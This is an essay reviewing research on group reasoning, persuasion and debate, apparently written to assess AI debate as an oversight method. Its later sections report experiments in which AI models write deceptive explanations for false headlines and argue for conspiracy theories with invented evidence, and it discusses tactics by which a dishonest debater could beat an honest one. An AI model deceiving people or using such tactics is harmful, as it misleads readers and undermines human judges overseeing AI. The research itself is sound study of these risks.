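People are most likely to pick the true side when someone who has found the answer can prove it to everyone else in a few sentences. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) used a puzzle of this kind in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The options are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined".

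The answer is "yes" whether or not Linda is married. If she is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Most people choose "cannot be determined" because they don't know whether Linda is married.

Psychologists call a problem an *intellective task* if people can show that an answer is correct using a system they share, such as logic or arithmetic. In a *judgmental task*, such as choosing the best painting in a competition, the group can't prove an answer correct in this way. Many tasks fall somewhere in between.

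### How much groups gain

The best-known results come from the Wason selection task. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. Participants are asked which cards they must turn over to test the claim that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many choose E and 4, but the right answer is E and 7. The 7 must be turned over because a vowel on its other side would disprove the claim, and the 4 can be left alone because no letter on its other side could do so.

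Moshman and Geil gave this task to students in 1998. According to Trouche and colleagues, 70% to 80% of those who discussed it in small groups solved it, compared with 10% to 20% of people working alone. Later writers usually quote 75% and 9%. Two later studies found smaller but still large gains, from 9% to 50% and from 20% to 63%.

The usual explanation is that one member solves the problem and persuades the rest, a pattern that psychologists call *truth wins*. This can't be the whole explanation. If each person has a probability *p* of solving the problem alone, the chance that a group of *n* people includes at least one solver is

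1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 10% of people start with the right answer, a group of five has a 41% chance of including at least one of them. If 20% do, the chance is 67%. Moshman and Geil's groups did better than that, so some groups probably worked out an answer that no member had at the start.

Trouche and colleagues could separate persuasion from discovery because they recorded everyone's answer before the discussion. Students at the University of Neuchâtel tried the marriage puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. Of the 87 students in the analysis, 19 (22%) solved it alone, and 55 (63%) had the right answer after the discussion. In five groups, a single student persuaded others who had all agreed on the same wrong answer.

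The researchers repeated the experiment with French ten-year-olds and three arithmetic problems. In one, three birds fly round a mountain together in 30 minutes, and the children had to say how long four birds would take (30 minutes, though 40 is tempting). In another, a girl's favourite book is 33rd from the left on her shelf and 44th from the right, and they had to say how many books she has (76, though 77 is tempting). In the third, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it again for €90, and they had to say how much he makes (€20, though many people say €10).

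| Problem | Groups with a correct member that ended correct | Groups without one that ended correct |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage (students) | 11 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Birds (children) | 6 of 6 | 1 of 17 |
| Books (children) | 8 of 9 | 6 of 14 |
| Stamp (children) | 8 of 13 | 2 of 6 |

Excluding the stamp problem, groups that included a member with the correct answer succeeded 25 times out of 26, and groups without one succeeded 10 times out of 42. Expert debate has an advantage over ordinary discussion because its rules guarantee that somebody argues for the true answer.

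People can accept a right answer without understanding it. After the discussion, the Neuchâtel students tried two new puzzles alone. The correct answer to one was "cannot be determined", so nobody could solve both by always answering "yes". Of the 55 students whose groups had reached the right answer, 31 solved both. The others may have followed the argument without being able to reproduce it, or may have gone along with the group.

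Few people expect groups to gain this much. Mercier, Trouche and colleagues (2015), in *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, asked psychologists who study reasoning, European managers, and people in the United States, India and Japan to estimate how well individuals and groups would do on the Wason task. Every sample, including the psychologists, underestimated how much discussion would help, and people did so even after learning the right answer or trying the task in a group.

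### When one correct member is enough

In 1986 the psychologists Laughlin and Ellis proposed four conditions for *demonstrability*, which is how far someone can show a correct answer to be correct to people who did not find it:

1. The group agrees on a system, such as algebra, for solving the problem.
2. It has enough information to solve the problem within that system.
3. Members who cannot solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution when somebody proposes one.
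4. Members who can solve it have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate the solution to the others.

The marriage puzzle usually meets all four conditions, but one group in Neuchâtel rejected "yes" even though a member had found that answer. The students understood the logic but had not agreed on the system, so the proof did not convince them. They objected that "married" and "not married" might not cover everyone, since a widower or a person in a civil union might not clearly fit either. Trouche and colleagues thought this objection defensible and left the group out of their analysis.

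In an experiment Levin and Druyan published in 1993, groups of children did worse on a physics problem after discussing it. The problem depended on the difference between ordinary and angular speed. Two points on a turning wheel complete each turn together, so they have the same angular speed, but the outer point travels further and so has a higher ordinary speed. The listeners did not know enough to recognise the right answer. Trouche and colleagues point out that 13-year-olds had probably never met this distinction, and that a child could have had sensible reasons for the wrong answer.

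The stamp problem probably failed on the last condition. Children who got it right had correctly added up the payments and receipts. But other children could reply that the collector gained €10, lost €10 by paying €80 for a stamp he had just sold for €70, and then gained €10 again. Trouche and colleagues suspect that the children with the right answer couldn't explain what was wrong with this. The mistake is to treat buying the stamp back as a loss, when it only begins a second, separate deal. In an earlier study, the share of undergraduates who gave the tempting answer fell from 46% to 12% when the two deals involved different objects. The honest side in a dispute may therefore need to explain the other side's error as well as prove its own answer.

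If researchers can blame every failure on an unmet condition, no result could count against the claim that truth wins when people can demonstrate it. Trouche and colleagues explained the children's failures after seeing them, although Johnson and Torcivia had found a similar pattern in 1967 among pairs of adults working on a similar problem. A better test would check beforehand whether listeners know the necessary concepts and whether solvers can answer the obvious objection.

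Some tasks only partly meet the conditions. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with four people working separately on problems that required inferring a hidden rule from examples. The groups did only as well as the second-best individual at finding the correct rule, but they matched the best individual at avoiding rules that the evidence had already excluded. Suppose the four of hearts and the eight of diamonds fit the hidden rule, and the five of hearts does not. Anyone can show that the rule isn't "red cards", because the five of hearts is red. But "even cards" and "even red cards" both fit, and no argument can decide between them without another example. Refuting a false rule is easier than proving the true one, and Irving and colleagues expect the same of debates.

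### Argument or confidence

Groups might also do well by following their most confident member. People who have solved a problem tend to be more confident, so the group would often be right without anyone evaluating an argument. If judges chose between experts this way, a dishonest expert could win just by sounding certain.

Some evidence supports this explanation. In 1997 Zarnoth and Sniezek gave pairs easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer when it was right, and 7 of 12 pairs did so when it was wrong. In 2013 Aramovich and Larson found that confidence affected which answers a group preferred, whether or not those answers were correct.

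Trouche and colleagues tested the idea by removing the signs of confidence. They asked 42 students in Paris to solve three puzzles, including the bat-and-ball puzzle. After each puzzle, the students read an argument by an earlier participant. The arguments were printed, so there was no tone of voice to hear, and none contained phrases such as "it's obvious" or "I guess". Students changed their minds in 18 of the 40 cases where they had answered wrongly and then read a correct argument, but in none of the 35 cases where they had answered correctly and then read an argument for a wrong answer.

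A larger online experiment with the marriage puzzle had a similar result. Of 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 65 switched after reading the correct argument, and 62 of them could then justify the answer properly. None of the 19 people who had been right switched. Initial confidence made little difference. Among those who had been wrong, 42% of the more confident half changed their minds, compared with 36% of the less confident half.

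The researchers also ran a version that resembles a very short debate, in which people read one argument for each answer. Of the 50 people who began with the usual wrong answer, 21 switched to the right one, and all five who began with the right answer kept it. Only 26 of the 55 (47%) therefore finished with the right answer, even though the proof takes two sentences.

To check whether the correct argument merely sounded cleverer, Trouche and colleagues kept the same arguments but changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person. The answer to that question depends on whether Linda is married. Only 1 of 26 people who correctly said "cannot be determined" gave up that answer after reading the arguments. The others evidently noticed that the logic no longer applied.

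Confidence did not decide the face-to-face discussions either, as long as the answer was easy to demonstrate. In 16 of the groups that discussed the marriage, bird or book problems, the most confident member did not have the right answer, yet the right answer won in 15 of them. With the stamp problem, it won in only 4 of 7 such groups. The numbers are small, but people seem to fall back on confidence when the correct member can't show why the rival answer is wrong.

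### Seeing answers and hearing reasons

If arguments are what matter, seeing other people's answers should not be enough. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, divided 226 first-year students into 12 groups averaging 19 people. Each group did both the bat-and-ball puzzle and the marriage puzzle. For each puzzle, everyone first worked alone for five minutes. Then students in half the groups could talk to their neighbours, while those in the other half could only look at their neighbours' answers.

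The right answer spread quickly through the groups that talked, even when only 2 of 14 students, or 3 of 24, had it at the start. It spread even though the most common confidence rating among students with wrong answers was 10, the maximum. In the silent groups, correct answers to the bat-and-ball puzzle increased no faster than they had when people worked alone, and correct answers to the marriage puzzle did not increase at all.

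Mercier and Claidière (2021) reanalysed these results in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* and reported that a majority had the right answer in 3 of 12 groups before discussion and in all 12 afterwards. But the original paper describes one group in which nobody found the answer before or during the discussion.

Claidière and colleagues then tested online whether people would accept the answer to the marriage puzzle because of who supported it. Some participants learned that 45 of 50 earlier participants had said "yes", and none of them changed their mind. When participants also read an argument for each answer, 62% of those who had been wrong switched to "yes", compared with 47% when they believed that only 5 of the 50 had said "yes". The samples were too small to show whether the size of the majority had an effect.

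The experimenters' authority was more persuasive than the number of people supporting an answer. When the experimenters told people the correct answer without proof, 39% of those who had been wrong accepted it, and 78% did when the experimenters added the proof. Only seven of the 22 people who accepted the answer without proof could justify it.

These participants ignored the kinds of evidence that Goldman recommends to novices, such as the number of people on each side. They lost little because they could assess the argument themselves. But someone who cannot follow a dispute between two toxicologists would be unwise to ignore what 45 of 50 toxicologists think.

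A good argument can also stay persuasive when people retell it. In another experiment, people read a correct argument for "yes", and those who changed their minds wrote their own versions for the next set of participants. The arguments were as persuasive after eight rounds as at the start. The researchers passed on only complete and correct versions, which helped keep the arguments persuasive. But when they gave people incomplete arguments, 18 of the 26 people who were persuaded wrote out the full reasoning, so they had evidently worked out the missing steps themselves.

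### Where the advantage shrinks or reverses

Aramovich and Larson found that people who were alone in having the right answer, and not very confident in it, tended to keep it to themselves, so it couldn't help the group. People can also withhold facts. Suppose that four members of a hiring committee like a candidate and a fifth knows that he forged a reference. Together they have enough information to reject him, but they can use it only if the fifth member speaks. In a debate between experts, the honest debater at least has a reason to reveal such a fact.

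When no proof is available, confidence matters more. Trouche and colleagues cite 2012 work by the psychologist Asher Koriat on questions about perception and general knowledge. He could reproduce the results of group discussion just by combining individuals' answers and giving more weight to the confident ones. On such questions, a group should do badly when the people who are wrong are the most confident.

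Exchanging opinions can make a group's decisions worse while making its estimates better. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith call this the crowd classification problem in their 2021 paper of that name. For example, five people might have to decide whether a project will cost more than £100,000, when it will actually cost £105,000. They share their estimates, and each person moves their own halfway towards the group's average of £92,000. The figures below are invented and are in thousands of pounds.

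| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dev | Eve | Average error | Correctly say "more than 100" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70 | 84 | 90 | 106 | 110 | 15.4 | 2 of 5 |
| After | 81 | 88 | 91 | 99 | 101 | 13.0 | 1 of 5 |

The average error has fallen, but Dev has switched to the wrong side. Becker and colleagues found that when people exchange information about a choice between two options, the majority usually grows, whether or not it is right. So groups that start mostly wrong tend to become more wrong, and their greater agreement makes them look more trustworthy. In Claidière and colleagues' discussions, by contrast, two students out of 14 could overturn the majority because they had a proof. Many disputes between experts require a choice between two answers and have no short proof, so they are more like the question of the project's cost than the marriage puzzle.

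Discussion can also go wrong when the group agrees at the start. Mercier and Landemore argue that like-minded people who discuss an issue mostly give each other more reasons for what they already think, and that their opinions become more extreme. A debate avoids this problem by assigning someone to disagree.

Groups do not gain equally on every logic problem. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, asked 239 Argentinian undergraduates to evaluate syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Groups did better than individuals overall, but not significantly better on the invalid arguments. An invalid argument can be hard to spot when its conclusion is true. "All dogs are animals, and some animals bark, so some dogs bark" seems valid until a group member thinks to replace "dogs" with "cats", which makes the conclusion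 false while the premises stay true.

### Estimates

Discussion sometimes helps even when nobody can prove the answer. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people in an auditorium eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first wrote down their own estimates. They then formed groups of five to discuss four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, they could revise their individual estimates.

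Individuals' errors fell by 31% on average after discussion. A second attempt without discussion brought hardly any improvement, so people had not simply benefited from more time to think. Averaging the answers of only four groups gave 49% less error than averaging the initial estimates of 1,400 people.

However, a single group's answer was not significantly better than the average of five people's initial estimates. The advantage became clear only when the researchers combined the answers of three or more groups. Discussion brought the answers within each group closer together but moved the groups' answers further apart, so averaging across groups cancelled out more of their errors. A person who hears only one discussion would miss most of this benefit.

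To find out how the groups had reached agreement, Navajas and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 people in a laboratory and questioned them afterwards. Participants gave "We shared arguments and reasoned together" an average rating of 7.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, well above the rating for averaging their estimates. People may not describe their own discussions accurately, so *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2025) examined what 125 groups of four wrote in online chatrooms. In this study, a group's answer did have about 39% less error than the average of its own members' initial estimates.

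Some groups in the chatrooms just combined their estimates. Others broke the question into parts, for instance by reasoning that the Eiffel Tower is about as tall as a building with 100 floors of 3.5 metres each. That gives 350 metres, which is 26 metres too high. Groups that broke questions up more tended to be more accurate, although the relationship was weak. In a second experiment, the researchers told half the groups to break questions into parts and the other half to share and combine their estimates. The groups that broke up the questions made smaller errors. In a third experiment, people who broke up questions in groups improved more than people who did so alone.

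The debate game relies on the same idea, since debaters are supposed to divide a large claim into parts that a judge can assess. But Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to questions with distinct answers, such as yes or no. A group can still estimate the tower's height usefully after small errors on each floor, but a single error about a step in a proof may lead a judge to choose the wrong side.

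Mercier and Claidière found that discussion in large groups helped less with estimates than with logical or mathematical problems. They tested 1,958 visitors to a science festival in 33 groups averaging 59 people. Some groups discussed logical or mathematical problems, and others discussed factual questions such as the number of lifts in the Empire State Building. On the logical and mathematical problems, discussion improved both individual answers and majority votes. On the factual questions, it improved individual answers, but the group's average answer either improved or stayed about the same.

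### What changes when experts compete

The people in these experiments wanted to find the right answer together, whereas a debater wants to win. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation*, Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) tested whether a shared goal is necessary by having people work on the Wason task in auctions where their interests conflicted. Participants learned as much as people in ordinary groups. But the researchers attribute this partly to feedback about payoffs, and a judge of experts rarely gets such feedback. The auctions also didn't assign anyone to defend a wrong answer.

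A member of a group can also say what she doesn't understand and ask for another explanation. This may be why nearly every group with a correct member solved the marriage puzzle, while fewer than half of the people who read the printed argument changed their minds. A judge who can question the debaters is in a similar position, unlike one who only reads a transcript.

Most importantly, the people who argued for wrong answers in Trouche and colleagues' experiments believed them. They had no reason to look for more persuasive arguments, and they didn't know which step of the proof they needed to attack. A paid advocate for "cannot be determined" would know which step to attack. He could raise the objection about widowers and civil unions that one group of students in Neuchâtel raised sincerely, and the discussion would shift from the two-sentence proof to what "married" means.

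## False claims that are well presented

An advocate who knows that an answer is false can still repeat his main point, add technical detail that explains nothing, or speak as if he had no doubts. Psychologists have found that some of these tactics make people more likely to believe the answer. In more recent experiments, researchers have had AI systems argue for false answers. These systems can produce a long, specific case for almost anything within seconds.

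### Repetition and ease of reading

People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. In a typical experiment, participants read trivia statements that few people could confirm from memory, and later rate the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, analysed ratings from 567 people after delays ranging from none to a month. The average truth rating was 4.52 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones, and the effect appeared at every delay.

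The usual explanation is *fluency*, the ease with which people read or understand something. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Hassan and Barber (2021) argue in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* that people learn to do this because fluency and truth often go together in everyday life. In their two experiments, statements seemed truer the more often people had seen them, up to 27 times. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, people also find a claim more believable when the colour of its print stands out clearly from the background.

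*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies of more than 31,000 people. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some weak results were never published. After correcting for this, the review estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a typical repeated statement would be rated truer than about 64% of new ones, rather than the 50% expected if repetition had no effect.

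Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who knew the correct answer. They checked what each participant knew to test researchers' assumption that repetition could not persuade anyone that, say, the Atlantic is the largest ocean. Participants evidently didn't always consult their own knowledge when a statement was easy to read.

Ye and colleagues note that repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable. It also has less influence when people rate a statement's accuracy the first time they see it. A debate judge is trying to work out what is true from the start, so repetition should matter less there than in experiments where people first read passively. But a debater usually has to repeat a false claim to refute it.

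### Technical detail and confidence

Irrelevant detail can make an explanation seem better. In 2008 the psychologist Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation that either gave a real reason or only restated the finding. As *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* describes, the researchers added irrelevant neuroscience to some explanations of each kind. For example, one finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. One explanation only restated this, saying that people make mistakes when they judge what others know. The neuroscience version added that brain scans had linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobes, which still doesn't explain why it happens.

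Eighty-one people without training in neuroscience rated good and bad explanations on a scale from −3 to 3. The bad explanations averaged −0.73 without neuroscience and 0.16 with it. Adding neuroscience hardly raised the ratings of the good explanations. A review, *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, reports that students in an introductory neuroscience class also rated bad explanations higher when they included neuroscience, so a little knowledge of the field did not prevent the mistake.

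Pictures of the brain do not seem to make an argument more convincing. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* cites two reviews and several other studies that failed to replicate a well-known study suggesting that they do. Length may matter more. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* summarises research in which people preferred longer explanations, and ones that named a phenomenon without explaining it.

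Confidence can mislead people too, as it misled 7 of 12 pairs in Zarnoth and Sniezek's experiment. With so few pairs, the true share could plausibly be from 28% to 85%. A developer can also instruct an AI model to sound certain, whichever answer it defends.

### False explanations from AI

An AI system can also give reasons for a wrong answer. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such reasons add to the answer's effect on people's beliefs. In the study, 589 Americans each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), read feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their ratings. For about half of the participants, the feedback only said "true" or "false". The others also read a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model. About half of the feedback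 was wrong.

According to one false headline, Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation supported this claim by describing a nationwide publicity bus tour that would stop in Raleigh.

When the system labeled a false headline true, belief in it rose by 0.71 points, and an explanation raised it by another 0.32. When the system labeled a true headline false, belief in it fell by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. Most of the harm came from the verdict alone, but the explanations made it considerably worse.

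Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that lies are more persuasive, because someone who already thinks a true headline is probably true can raise her rating only a little but can lower it a lot.

People believed false headlines less, by 0.35 points, when the explanation's conclusion did not follow from its reasons. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely than others to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation. They may have overestimated their knowledge, but the researchers did not test this.

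These results fit the experiments on puzzles, in which people rejected arguments that didn't support the conclusion. A reader can often check whether reasons support a conclusion without knowing whether the reasons are true. Mercier's confidence in listeners seems justified for this kind of check, but Alexander's experience with Velikovsky shows that the check helps little when somebody has chosen or invented the facts.

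### Arguing for conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models are more persuasive in conversation when they argue for the truth. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers accepted only ratings between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classed about 91% of the theories as false, so arguing for one nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence in all but the third experiment.

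The table gives the average change in belief, in points.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, instructed to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The first two experiments found no significant difference in persuasiveness between arguing for the theories and arguing against them. In the fourth experiment, which used newer models, Gemini was more persuasive against the theories, while Claude and Grok were somewhat more persuasive for them. The other new model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory when instructed to promote it, so belief fell by 14.0 points.

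People did not notice that they were hearing the worse case. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of the arguments for the theories at 4.11 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.84 for the arguments against. They also said they had learned more from the model that supported the theory. Costello and colleagues suggest that this model may have seemed more agreeable because people had chosen theories they already found partly credible.

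The truth had some advantages that don't show in the averages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points towards the model's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. In the fourth experiment, people also wrote a social media post about the theory and said whether they would share it. The share willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after people heard the case against it. The largest rise after they heard the case for it was 8.8 points, with Claude. People seem more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe.

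Later correction more than reversed the effect on belief. After the AI had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information. A second model then rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the conversation. One participant in the second experiment was initially 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, 99% confident after talking to the model that promoted this theory, and 10% confident after the correction.

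Telling the model to use only accurate information also helped. It cut the effect of arguing for a theory by roughly two-thirds, without significantly reducing the effect of arguing against one. Part of the reason is that the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead as it presented accurate facts. When it did argue for the theory, it was 64% as effective as the standard model.

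A rule against false statements stops a dishonest advocate from inventing evidence, but the advocate can still mislead people by leaving out facts. Someone promoting the aircraft theory could truthfully say that governments have experimented with cloud seeding, and not mention that the trails behind ordinary aircraft are condensation. In the first two experiments, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief in the theories by about 11 points.

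### Persuading people by saying more

In the first of these experiments, the models wrote about 820 words per conversation and the participants about 120. This imbalance may explain much of why AI is persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people who tried to change strangers' minds about British policy questions. One group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the questions, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

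Talking to a debater moved people's agreement by 8.3 percentage points compared with a conversation about something unrelated. Talking to an AI model moved it by 4.6 points more than talking to a debater did. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. After the coaching, the AI still moved agreement by 4.1 points more than the debaters did.

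The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly their message length and speed. It had previously averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims the AI made in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

Across the different groups of humans and AI models, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Listeners had almost no ability to tell when a speaker was giving them false information: the share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of just 0.05 with their sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.)

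Confident language did not explain the AI's success. The models used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders but also hedged less, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce the AI's lead. People may rely on a confident manner when they have little else to judge by, but here they had dozens of apparent facts.

It is less clear why the number of claims matters. Each claim might add a little support, or a longer list might be more likely to contain a point that convinces a particular listener. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of how strong the case is. This last possibility is the most worrying for debate, because a dishonest debater could then benefit from weak points that nobody has time to answer.

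Most of the effect was temporary. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. But this fading does little to help a judge who has to give a verdict straight away.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to 19 AI models about political issues. The researchers checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and rated 81% as accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. For example, when the instructions emphasised facts and evidence, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. Listeners therefore heard at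 least nine inaccurate claims per conversation with the first instructions and about two with the others.

The inaccurate claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told another model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but became no more persuasive. Models that tried to say more also got more wrong, and listeners responded to how much they said. This suggests that an honest debater with plenty of relevant facts could be just as persuasive as a liar. But the honest debater would have no advantage, and some true answers have only a few facts in their favour.

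Results from conversations may also overstate how persuasive a dishonest debater could be in writing. In the 2025 study, talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a single 200-word message from it, and a judge who only reads a debate doesn't talk with the debaters.

### One voice and two

In nearly all of these AI experiments, people heard only one side, so the results show how persuasive a false case can be when nobody answers it, but not whether it would win against a true one. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) calls its conversations debates, but GPT-4's opponent was the person it was trying to persuade, and nobody judged between them.

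Listeners could think of the objections themselves, but they may not make the effort. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many saw little point in arguing with something they thought could not be persuaded. An opposing debater would raise objections whether or not the judge made the effort.

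A few studies have let people compare two sides. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes later research by Weisberg's group in which people chose between a good explanation and a bad one. They generally chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. An honest debater might therefore need to match an opponent's technical language, even where plain language would explain the point better.

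Si and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tried something similar with 80 people who were checking factual claims. When a language model gave a single explanation, people relied on it too much if it was wrong. They relied less on wrong explanations when the model explained both why the claim might be true and why it might be false, but they still did not do significantly better than people who used a search engine. Neither explanation responded to the other, so the experiment resembled double consultancy more than debate. The model is also several generations old.

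An AI model that is skilled with words will not necessarily beat a human opponent before an audience. *This House Debates AI* describes 100 debates between the language model Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters, with five people rating each debate. The model won 51.2% of the time. It was older than most of the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2026, so the close result may be due to its age rather than the presence of an opponent. The motions were also matters of opinion, so neither side was defending a known falsehood.

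Liu and colleagues' detective-story experiment is the most direct test of how presentation affects a dispute over what is true. The selected rhetorical tricks shifted verdicts even though both sides argued.

### What an opponent can repair

An opponent can help most when a false case depends on invented evidence or omissions. The corrections in Costello and colleagues' experiments show how large the benefit can be. In the fourth experiment, a second model also gave people a correction after they heard the case against a theory. That correction left the effect of the case intact, so the second model did not just push people back towards their original opinions.

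A debate would be harder for the honest side than this experiment was. The correcting model had read the entire conversation, including the first model's instructions, and the first model could not reply. The researchers had also warned participants that they might have heard false information. In a debate, the dishonest side can accuse the honest side of inventing evidence, so the judge hears the same accusation from both sides, with no experimenter to say which one is true.

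Equal word limits can stop one side from saying more, but refuting a false claim can still take more words than making it. Suppose each debater has 300 words, a claim takes 20, and a proper refutation takes 60. The dishonest debater can make 15 claims, while the honest one can refute only five and then has no room to argue for the true answer. Refuting one claim should be enough under the rules Irving and colleagues proposed, but a judge who is impressed by the number of claims will notice the ten that the honest debater didn't answer.

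Having an opponent also doesn't give the judge a way to check facts. If the dishonest debater cites a medical trial that never took place, the honest one can say so. But unless the judge can look up the trial to see who is right, they have only two contradictory statements.

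## Rival human experts before a lay audience

A judge who can't check what two experts say may still be able to tell which one to believe. Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, studied this using disputes that consisted of little more than the contradiction between the experts. They gave students mathematics problems from the SAT, an American university admissions test. Each problem had two possible answers and a 60-second time limit. Students earned 50 cents for a correct answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for a blank.

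Before each problem, the experimenter usually picked two participants at random to be the experts and showed them the correct answer. One expert gained 50 cents for every participant who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every one who answered wrongly. The other expert's payments were the reverse. Everyone knew that one expert wanted them to succeed and the other wanted them to fail, but not which was which. Each expert then chose to say "a" or "b", and either could lie. The experimenter read the statements aloud so that nobody could judge the experts by their voices.

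Milgrom and Roberts had shown that competition can bring out the truth when the parties cannot lie. In this experiment the experts could lie, and competition alone did little good. Participants with above-average SAT scores earned about 19 cents per problem, compared with 16 cents for similar people who heard no experts. Those with lower scores earned 7 cents, compared with 9. A wrong answer cancelled out a right one, so someone who got 57% of the problems right and the rest wrong would earn 7 cents per problem. The lower scorers weren't bad at mathematics, as some had done better than 87% of the people who take the test.

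### Penalties, checks and reasons

Boudreau and McCubbins then changed the rules. In some conditions, an expert who lied paid a fixed penalty. In others, the experimenter checked the statements and replaced any false one with the correct answer before reading it out. When the chance of a check was 50%, participants didn't know whether the experimenter had checked the statements. In another condition, each expert had three turns to give reasons and reply to the other, and participants read the transcript.

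The table gives earnings in cents per problem. These are estimates from a statistical model, which is why one is above the 50-cent maximum. Hard problems are those that fewer than half of the people without experts answered correctly.

| Condition | Lower scorers | Higher scorers | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Two experts | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
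| $15 penalty for lying | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| $1 penalty for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| Every statement checked | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |
| 50% chance of a check | 32 | 29 | 50 | −9 |
| Experts exchange reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |

The $15 penalty worked because it made lying unprofitable. For each participant who switched from the right answer to the wrong one, the dishonest expert gained 50 cents instead of losing 50 cents, a difference of $1. There were usually 11 participants, so a lie could earn at most $11 more than the truth, which was less than the penalty. The researchers quizzed participants to make sure they understood the payments. Participants could then trust both experts without knowing any mathematics, and the gap between higher and lower scorers almost disappeared.

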